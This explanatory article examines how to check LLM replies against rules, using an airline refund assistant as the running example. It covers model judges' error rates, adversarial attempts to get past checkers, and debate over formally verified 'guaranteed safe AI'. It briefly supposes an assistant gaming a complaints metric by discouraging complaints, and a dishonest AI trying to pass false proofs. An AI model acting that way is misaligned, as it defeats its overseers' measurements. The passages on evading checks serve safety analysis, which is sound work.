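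BEAVER also needs the model's probabilities for every token. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can get them for models with public weights, but an airline that uses a commercial model through an API usually can't. The bounds apply only to the exact weights and sampling method tested, so the airline has to recompute them if it updates the model.

A proved bound is also less meaningful when the checker makes mistakes. For toxicity, Suresh and colleagues used a trained classifier, Detoxify. If Detoxify wrongly labels a blunt but polite sentence as toxic, BEAVER counts the sentence as a violation. The airline could similarly use a language model as the checker for rule (c), which forbids contradicting the refund policy, as long as the model always gave the same verdict on the same reply. BEAVER would then bound the probability that the checker accepts a reply, which may differ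 from the probability that the reply agrees with the policy.

Checking the reasoning that some models write before they answer also doesn't reliably show whether the answer satisfies a constraint. Suresh and colleagues examined cases in which the code drafted in the reasoning satisfied the security rule, then bounded the probability that the final answer did too. They certified the answer as risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other.

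### From a sample to all replies

A bound for one prompt doesn't apply to other prompts. To estimate the proportion of risky prompts in a much larger collection, Suresh and colleagues drew their 300 prompts from it at random and computed a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval. With 95% confidence, at least 46% of the prompts in the code collection were risky for Llama 3.3 70B. The proofs cover only the sampled prompts, so the result for the whole collection is a statistical inference, and it doesn't extend to messages of a different kind.

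The airline can use the same statistics without access to the model's probabilities. If a fraction $p$ of replies break a rule, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen replies include no violation is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.003$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 5%. So if staff read 1,000 random replies and find no violations, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of replies break the rule. At 1,000 replies a day, that still allows almost three violations daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, staff would have to read about 300,000 replies without finding a violation.

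Nobody at the airline is going to read 300,000 replies, so a language model may have to judge them, and its mistakes distort the estimate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 replies break a rule, and that a judge flags 90% of violations and 5% of acceptable replies. It will flag about 9 bad replies and 50 good ones, so the violation rate will look like 5.9% instead of 1%. An airline that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

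$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Here $q$ is the share of all replies that the judge flags, $t$ the share of violations it flags, and $f$ the share of acceptable replies it flags. With the figures above, the correction gives the true rate of 1%. But if the airline thinks $f$ is 4% when it is 5%, the estimate is 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. When violations are rare, the airline needs to measure $f$ very accurately.

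*PROBE* (2026), a study of agents that must follow written policies, shows how large the distortion can be. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases under four policies and disagreed on only one case. The model judge flagged 77% of the cases, while the researchers found violations in 20%. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed only four violations. For one policy the study ranks as critical, all the judge's alarms were false.

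Model judges did better in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which compared them with trained human reviewers on two content policies. The paper scored both against labels decided by experts, using the F1 score, which is high only if a reviewer catches most violations and raises few false alarms. A majority vote of three models scored 1.8 points below a single human reviewer on one policy and 0.6 below on the other. A majority vote of three people beat the single reviewer by 3.4 and 2.7 points.

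### Giving judges less to judge

A judge has fewer chances to make mistakes if programs handle everything they can. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, describe a system called NSVIF that divides the work this way. Given an instruction and the text that a model wrote in response, NSVIF works as follows:

1. A language model lists the constraints in the instruction and writes a logical formula for how they combine.
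2. It sorts them into constraints that code can test, such as a word count, and constraints that need judgement, such as a positive tone.
3. It writes a short program for each constraint of the first kind, and a separate question to a model judge for each of the second.
4. A solver combines the answers into a verdict on the whole text.

Su and colleagues also built VIFBENCH to test systems of this kind. It contains 820 writing tasks, each with a response. Of the responses, 391 obey every constraint and 429 break at least one. The table compares NSVIF with simpler methods, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

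| Method | Correct verdicts | Bad texts passed, of 429 | Good texts blocked, of 391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model judge | 57.4% | 347 | 2 |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 73.8% | 41 | 173 |
| Judge that debates in several roles | 78.4% | 117 | 60 |
| Separate judgement of each constraint, plus the solver | 84.1% | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF | 95.0% | 23 | 18 |

The optimised prompt accepted far fewer bad texts than the single judge, but mostly because it was stricter. Judging each constraint separately reduced total errors much more, and replacing some judgements with code removed most of the remaining errors. The judges often had trouble with word counts because GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them.

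All 23 bad texts got through NSVIF because GPT-4.1 changed them while passing them to the checking program, and the changed versions complied. This seems easy to fix, since ordinary software could copy the text instead. NSVIF also blocked 18 good texts, 12 of them because the model judge gave wrong verdicts.

The 95% is probably too optimistic for refund replies. VIFBENCH has only two kinds of constraint that need judgement, topic and tone, which Su and colleagues chose because people seldom disagree about them. NSVIF also depends on a capable model. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF gave the right verdict only 60.4% of the time, mainly because the model put constraints in the wrong group. It sometimes tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". But these models are older, and a current one would probably be a better judge on its own.

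The airline already has programs for rule (a), on valid JSON, and for the amount field in rule (b). NSVIF's approach would still leave rules (c) and (d), which most need a reader, to the model judge. But it could help the assistant correct its mistakes, because it identifies the constraint that failed. Su and colleagues tested this on nine tasks that GPT-4.1 had got wrong. When given an explanation of what failed, GPT-4.1 corrected all nine in fewer than five attempts. When told only that the text had failed, it could not correct three of them in 15 attempts.

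### How accurate model judges are

Rule (c) resembles the well-studied task of deciding whether a document supports a claim. LLM-AggreFact, a standard test of this, has 29,320 human-labelled claims. Its main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that their company's checker, which combines the answers of three models, scored 79.5%. The best single model on the public leaderboard scored almost exactly the same. Results varied widely between the 11 collections in the test. The checker scored over 90% on one and 60% on another, where the other leading systems did no better.

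Two of the three models, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones. If an airline's judge had these error rates and 10 of 1,000 daily replies were wrong, it would let about three wrong replies through and hold back about 109 good ones.

Judges can be much more reliable if the airline acts only on their most confident verdicts. Both models confidently judged 5,911 claims, a fifth of the total, to be supported, and they were right about 98.7% of those. The airline could send replies that pass this test immediately and examine the rest more carefully. This is a useful division of work, but 74 of the 5,911 claims were unsupported.

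*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on rules closer to the airline's. It has 318 simulated customer-service conversations, 85 of them with an airline, and the agent breaks a known rule in some of its messages. For each message, the judge must identify the rule that applies and decide whether the agent broke it.

| Judge | Violations recognised, airline | Airline conversations with no mistakes |
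|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5 | 81.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.6% | 49.1% |
| Small judge trained for the task | 88.5% | 51.5% |

The results in the last column look alarming partly because a conversation has about 15 messages, and a mistake on any one of them makes the whole conversation count as wrong. A verdict also counts as wrong if the judge names the wrong guideline, even when it correctly finds that the agent did nothing wrong. An airline that only wants to know whether it may send a message can ignore many of these mistakes. The violations were also unusually hard to detect, because Yang and colleagues kept only those that another model judge had missed.

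The pattern of GPT-5's mistakes is more worrying. It tended to be too strict when the agent had followed the rules and too lenient when the agent had broken them. For example, it demanded exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase, but accepted agents that continued a conversation when the rules required a transfer to a person. Making such a judge generally stricter or more lenient would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. The small judge had only eight billion parameters and learned from 1,400 simulated airline examples. Its results suggest that training on an airline's own rules may help more than using a larger model.

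A model judge can agree with people on most cases and still miss rare violations. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two human annotators and a committee of three leading models examined 30 runs of AI agents on a benchmark called ClawsBench. The committee agreed with the annotators' final verdict on 24 runs, or 80%, but found only one of the five violations they had identified. A checker that approved every run would have agreed with the annotators on 25. Five violations are too few to estimate how often the committee misses them, but the result shows why an airline should always ask what share of violations a judge catches.

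Judges do well on some tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI systems for undesirable behaviour, people and a model judge decided whether each of 90 responses contained a specific violation. Pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of the responses, and the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement on narrow questions about coding agents, such as which files an agent had read. The judges did worse at judging whether an agent had followed its instructions overall, because this required keeping track of every action in a long log.

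### Agreement between judges and agreement with people

If two judges disagree about whether a reply misleads, the obvious remedy is to define "mislead" in more detail. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested an automatic version of this remedy with five judges from three companies. They split each set of grading instructions into separate criteria and found the ones the judges disagreed on most. A language model then read the disputed cases and the judges' reasons and rewrote those criteria.

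On summaries of news articles, the rewriting raised the judges' agreement with each other from 0.577 to about 0.646, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen other criteria made little difference. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not improve. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to count as an effect under the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

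One likely reason is that the model rewriting the criteria was not given the people's verdicts. It could replace an ambiguous sentence with a clear one, but it could not determine which meaning people had intended. The airline's staff can decide that themselves, so a definition they write may work better. They would still have to compare the judges' verdicts with their own on new replies, because the judges might agree with each other while all applying the same wrong interpretation.

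How much a definition helps also depends on what it refers to. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges came closest to human raters when a criterion referred to something visible in the text, and did worse when its meaning depended on the raters' habits or the wider group of texts they had in mind. Similarly, in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), agreement between judges and people was 88% of the agreement among people for ratings of how well an answer did its task, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective scales.

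The airline could add to rule (d), against misleading passengers, that a reply must name the type of ticket if it states how long a refund takes. Judges could probably apply this consistently, since they would only have to check whether the reply names one. The addition would catch the sentence about most refunds arriving within a week, but not the Friday deadline for the passenger in Auckland.

### When someone is trying to get past the checker

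All these error rates are averages over some collection of texts. A user who wants a forbidden reply looks for messages that the checker gets wrong rather than picking them at random. Amer and colleagues' lower bound on expected loss, $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, covers this case. It is the product of the chance that a user is an adversary, the chance that the adversary succeeds and the minimum loss from a success.

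The bound holds because an adversary is present and succeeds in a fraction $\alpha\sigma$ of uses, and each of these uses incurs a loss of at least $\lambda$. The other uses cannot reduce the total, because no loss is negative. The proof does not use the checker's average error.

Suppose the airline's checker lets through one bad reply in 10,000 ordinary conversations, at a cost of $100 each. That is one cent per conversation, or $10 a day for 1,000 conversations. Now suppose that one user in 2,000 is an adversary who makes 30 attempts, each with an independent 2% chance of success, and that a success costs at least $650, about what Air Canada had to pay. The adversary's overall chance of success is

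$$\sigma = 1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

and the bound is $0.0005 \times 0.45 \times \$650$, or about 15 cents per conversation. Adversaries therefore cost the airline at least $148 a day, nearly 15 times as much as ordinary mistakes. If engineers halved the error rate on ordinary replies, the airline would save $5 a day, and the adversaries might succeed as often as before.

Limiting each user to three attempts would reduce $\sigma$ to about 0.06 and the bound to $19 a day. Capping refunds would reduce $\lambda$. Neither measure requires a better judge. But the bound is a minimum, so actual losses could be high even if the bound is low. Real attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because people learn from their failures.

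The airline has to measure or assume the formula's inputs. It could hire 100 testers to try to obtain a forbidden reply. If all of them failed, it could conclude with 95% confidence that $\sigma$ is below 3% for people like those testers, but someone more skilled might still succeed. Amer and colleagues point out that a checker is not sound just because one adversary fails to defeat it.

They recommend stating a rule about meaning as a tolerated error rate and specifying the kind of use and adversary it applies to. For rule (c), the airline might require that at most one reply in 1,000 to ordinary passengers contradicts the policy, and that at most 3% of hired testers can obtain such a reply in three attempts. Staff could test the first requirement by reading about 3,000 random replies, and the 100 testers could test the second. These samples would be large enough only if neither test found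 a violation.

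## Positions on how far formal verification should be pursued

Some researchers think a measured error rate may be good enough for an airline but not for AI systems that could do far more damage. They want mathematical guarantees about what such systems do in the world. Critics reply that nobody can describe the world precisely enough to prove those guarantees.

Advocates of formal verification accept that no algorithm can decide the behaviour of every program, and they propose building systems that people can prove safe. Critics object mainly to problems with modelling, measurement and the meaning of words such as "harm", which would remain even if every rule were decidable.

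### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose certifying AI systems using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails, assuming the world model is right.

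The airline needs almost no world model to check the amount field under rule (b), because a program only has to compare the refund with the fare. Proving that a reply follows rule (d), which forbids misleading the passenger, would require a model of what passengers conclude from the reply and what happens when they act on it. For the passenger in Auckland, that model would also have to cover the international post.

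In the formal version, the specification assigns a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1 to each pair of an AI system $\pi$ and a world model $m$. For the airline, this could be the probability that no reply sent today costs a passenger money. The verifier computes a range for that number, and the airline uses the assistant only if the whole range is acceptable, for example above 0.99.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building such checks into hardware. Powerful computers would run only programs that came with a proof of compliance. AI systems would write the programs and the proofs, while people would control the specifications. Even a dishonest AI could not get a false proof past a correct checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of these programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, with AI tools extracting what the networks have learned.

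Tegmark and Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers are finite, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it.

This argument proves less than it seems to. One can in principle prove a true safety property of a finite computer by listing every state the machine can reach, but for a machine with one gigabyte of memory, the number of possible states has more than two billion digits. A proof may therefore exist that nobody can find or store. The completeness theorem also does not show that the axioms describe the hardware or the people who use it.

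### Defining harm

Advocates of formal verification think harm is hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so checking the rule requires a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

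A simpler measure can stand in for harm, but it may fail once a system optimises for it. Suppose the airline measures misleading replies by counting complaints. An assistant might learn to reduce complaints by convincing passengers that complaining is pointless. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore warn that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system is good at planning.

One proposed starting point is a causal definition of harm. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility representing what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

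We can apply this definition to the passenger in Auckland, who has one day to get a paper form to London. Suppose the passenger posts the form, misses the deadline and gets a utility of 0.2. If the assistant had recommended phoning for an extension, the utility would have been 0.6. With a default of 0.5, the assistant's reply caused harm. But if the airline sets the default at 0.1, because people who claim this late usually get nothing, the same reply caused no harm. The definition makes the disagreement precise but doesn't settle it, because someone still has to choose the default. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that using the definition in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

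Tegmark and Omohundro recommend working on valuable properties that are much easier to state, such as a computer being inaccessible without valid credentials, before trying to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct".

### Whether the model matches the world

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, names Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques.

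Dickson mainly argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

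The advocates reply that they do not promise certainty. Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can itself involve probabilities, so the approach does not require a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$.

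This fairly answers the charge that they promise perfection, but the guarantee depends heavily on $\epsilon$. Suppose each refund reply is one step and the airline sends 1,000 a day. If $\epsilon$ is one in 1,000, the guarantee for a whole day is only about 37%. To reach 99%, $\epsilon$ must be about one in 100,000. To establish that with 95% confidence, the airline would have to check about 300,000 of the model's predictions without finding an error. The proof would then depend on the same kind of sampling it was meant to improve on.

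In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the scheme only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the world model is accurate enough, and would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage if outsiders can examine the assumptions, though it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

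Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict how a new virus affects people, one would need to simulate it in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Even a perfect simulation would need detailed measurements of a real body to start from. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this last point in a footnote, saying that facts such as a molecule's toxicity do not follow from physics alone and that one has to infer the missing information from data.

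How damaging Dickson's objection is depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That guarantee might require little more than comparing each order with a list, so the objection does not affect the proposal. But they also describe a system that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below some bound, and the objection to that system seems right.

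People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This approach, called over-approximation, is sound if the set is large enough. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could do this for human psychology, or write a specification that an AI will not exploit. The airline would face a similar difficulty. If its model included every way a passenger might misread a sentence, the verifier would reject almost every reply, but if it left some out, the proof would not cover passengers who misread the reply in those ways.

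Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan, so a model good enough for the attacker may be far from good enough for the proof. People might also be unable to inspect the model.

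Finally, Dickson asks how a user would know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them, or to a chatbot they reach over the internet. Ammann, an advocate of formal verification, lists this among the open problems in *Safeguarded AI*, an updated plan for a British research programme, and suggests that cryptography and supply-chain security may help.

### Specifying the whole system instead of each part

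Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2022) take a position between these two in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*. They want strong, ideally provable assurances, but present them as a long engineering programme that should also use other methods. Seshia also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so the middle position overlaps with that of the advocates. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* names five challenges and offers three principles for each, and the table gives the main ones.

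| Challenge | What makes it hard | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Designers don't know everything the system will meet or how people will behave | Use probabilities where data support them and sets of possible behaviours elsewhere; identify the assumptions a proof needs and monitor them; learn models of people from data |
| Writing specifications | Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera | Specify the whole system first; combine yes-or-no rules with numerical scores; infer specifications from data |
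| Modelling learned components | Neural networks have huge numbers of inputs and parameters | Generate simpler abstractions automatically |
| Making verification fast enough | The whole system is too large to analyse at once | Prove properties of the parts and combine them |
| Designing systems to be correct from the start | The methods are new and depend on progress with the other challenges | Use formal methods during training; connect proofs made in advance with monitoring during use |

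Seshia and colleagues' main example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects an obstacle. A neural network classifies what the camera sees, and the number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels has more than four million digits. The researchers start from a requirement on the whole car, that it keeps a minimum distance from any object, rather than trying to define a correct classification for every image. They then work out what the network must get right for the car to meet that requirement. If the network mistakes a van for a lorry, for example, the car may still stop in time.

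They also explain why a model of the environment cannot allow for every behaviour. If the surrounding cars might do anything, an accident is always possible and the verifier will report many false alarms. This is a problem for the proposal to over-approximate human behaviour, so they recommend using probabilities wherever the data are good enough.

The airline could also set requirements for the whole refund process, for example by promising to honour any offer the assistant makes, up to the fare. A reply that contradicts the policy would then cost the airline money but would not leave the passenger worse off, and staff would have to interpret a message only if someone disputed it. The airline could prove that its payment software never pays out more than the fare. The promise would get the passenger in Denver a refund, but it would not help the one in Auckland, to whom the assistant made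 no false offer.

Monitoring a proof's assumptions is useful even for simple rules. For example, the proof of the refund cap assumes that the refund and the fare are in the same currency, and the software can check this before each payment.

### From a gatekeeper to a firewall

The largest test of the advocates' ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme, has changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set it up with Dalrymple as director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

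In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI systems for this work because general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for the team to software tools for modelling and proof.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One of its leading ideas is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American programme, HACMS, provides some evidence that this can work. Its verified components, such as the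 seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

The stated reasons for this change are the speed of AI progress and the political outlook, not the critics' objections. The change did not follow a failed attempt to specify harm in general. The new focus still avoids most of Dickson's objections, since a firewall handles data in known formats and its designers can state what it should block. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers most of the approach unready but thinks that AI could help with software security in this way.

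### When blocking more does not make people safer

A gatekeeper and a cautious checker both block any text they cannot show to be acceptable. Amer and colleagues argue that blocking is not automatically the safe choice, because a blocked text might have contained a warning or a remedy.

Suppose the assistant writes to the passenger in Auckland, "A letter will not reach London by Friday, so please phone us today." A cautious checker that passes only what it can derive from the refund policy will block this warning, because the policy contains nothing about the post. The same checker will pass the original reply about the Friday deadline, which is misleading but follows from the policy.

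Specifications can fail to count such losses. Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to the system doing nothing. By that measure, an assistant that stays silent can never do harm. Under the definition from Dalrymple and colleagues, silence can count as harmful if a reply would have helped and the passenger ends up below the default. They also note that switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe, so a system needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state.

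Amer and colleagues connect their objection to their theorem about exact guards, which block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. A guarantee that a guard will block every forbidden text and pass any permitted text someone might need requires an exact guard, because someone might need any of the permitted texts. No exact guard exists if the rule is undecidable and the model can produce any text. A weaker guarantee may still be possible, because several texts can serve the same need. For the airline, a fixed message with a phone number that staff answer might be enough.

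Amer and colleagues present their examples as possibilities, not as findings about any particular guard, so their argument does not show how often guards withhold something important. They also do not conclude that companies should release everything. An airline could estimate how often its own guard withholds something important by having staff read random samples of both blocked and sent replies.

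The airline's targets for ordinary passengers and hired testers already include a tolerated error rate, the conditions of use and the assumed adversary. For rules about meaning, Amer and colleagues also want the written policy to state who reviews the mistakes. They insist that reviewers do more than approve each decision. Reviewers need the information and time to judge a case, and the authority to change the rule or suspend the system. At the airline, they would need to see the passenger's booking and be able to have an unclear sentence in the policy rewritten.

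Reviewers also need sources other than the replies the checker lets through. If it blocks every reply acknowledging that the policy is confusing, the remaining replies will make the policy look clear.

### Do narrow guarantees add up?

In a scenario from the Center for AI Safety's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a barrier at every stage, including design software that rejects dangerous molecules, and synthesisers and drones that will not operate without a safety proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also value partial successes and recommend several layers of defence.

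Layers can help a great deal if they fail independently. If two independent barriers each miss one attempt in 100, only one in 10,000 will get past both. But if both use the same list of known pathogens, both will miss any virus that is not on it. The barriers also have to cover every route to the harm, and the proofs for the individual barriers do not establish this claim about the world. Even if the airline proved that its replies are valid JSON, that no refund exceeds the fare and that its software never sends a blocked message, the passenger in Auckland would still miss the deadline.

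Narrow guarantees are still worth having where a single barrier, such as a cap on payments, completely blocks a serious harm. Dickson, too, expects formal verification to keep making software and vehicles safer, but objects to presenting such results as steps towards a proof that an AI system will do no harm.

### What cheaper proofs change

The advocates have been largely right that proofs would take less human effort. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon do most of the work of writing them. After the reasoning models R1 and o3 were released, Omohundro wrote in *All of Steve_Omohundro's Comments + Replies* that he expected verified software to become widely available. By late 2026, AI systems were writing proofs about compiled programs, work that would once have taken experts years.

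This is consistent with the view of Dickson, who had accepted that AI was likely to help with proofs but doubted that it would help with models of the world and specifications. Ammann likewise expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and part of the programme's budget funds tools that help people examine them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue on economic grounds that developers can reuse specifications and verification methods but must repeat tests for each new AI system. This holds for the airline's refund cap, because the proof concerns the code around the language model and remains valid when the airline replaces the model. For a rule such as (d), the airline would first need a specification good enough to reuse.

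AI may also speed up that work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise specifications and to find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. For a refund policy, it might find the case of a passenger who waited five hours for a delayed flight and then took it. Finding such cases used to take experts hours and may soon take minutes, but the airline will still have to decide whether to refund that passenger.
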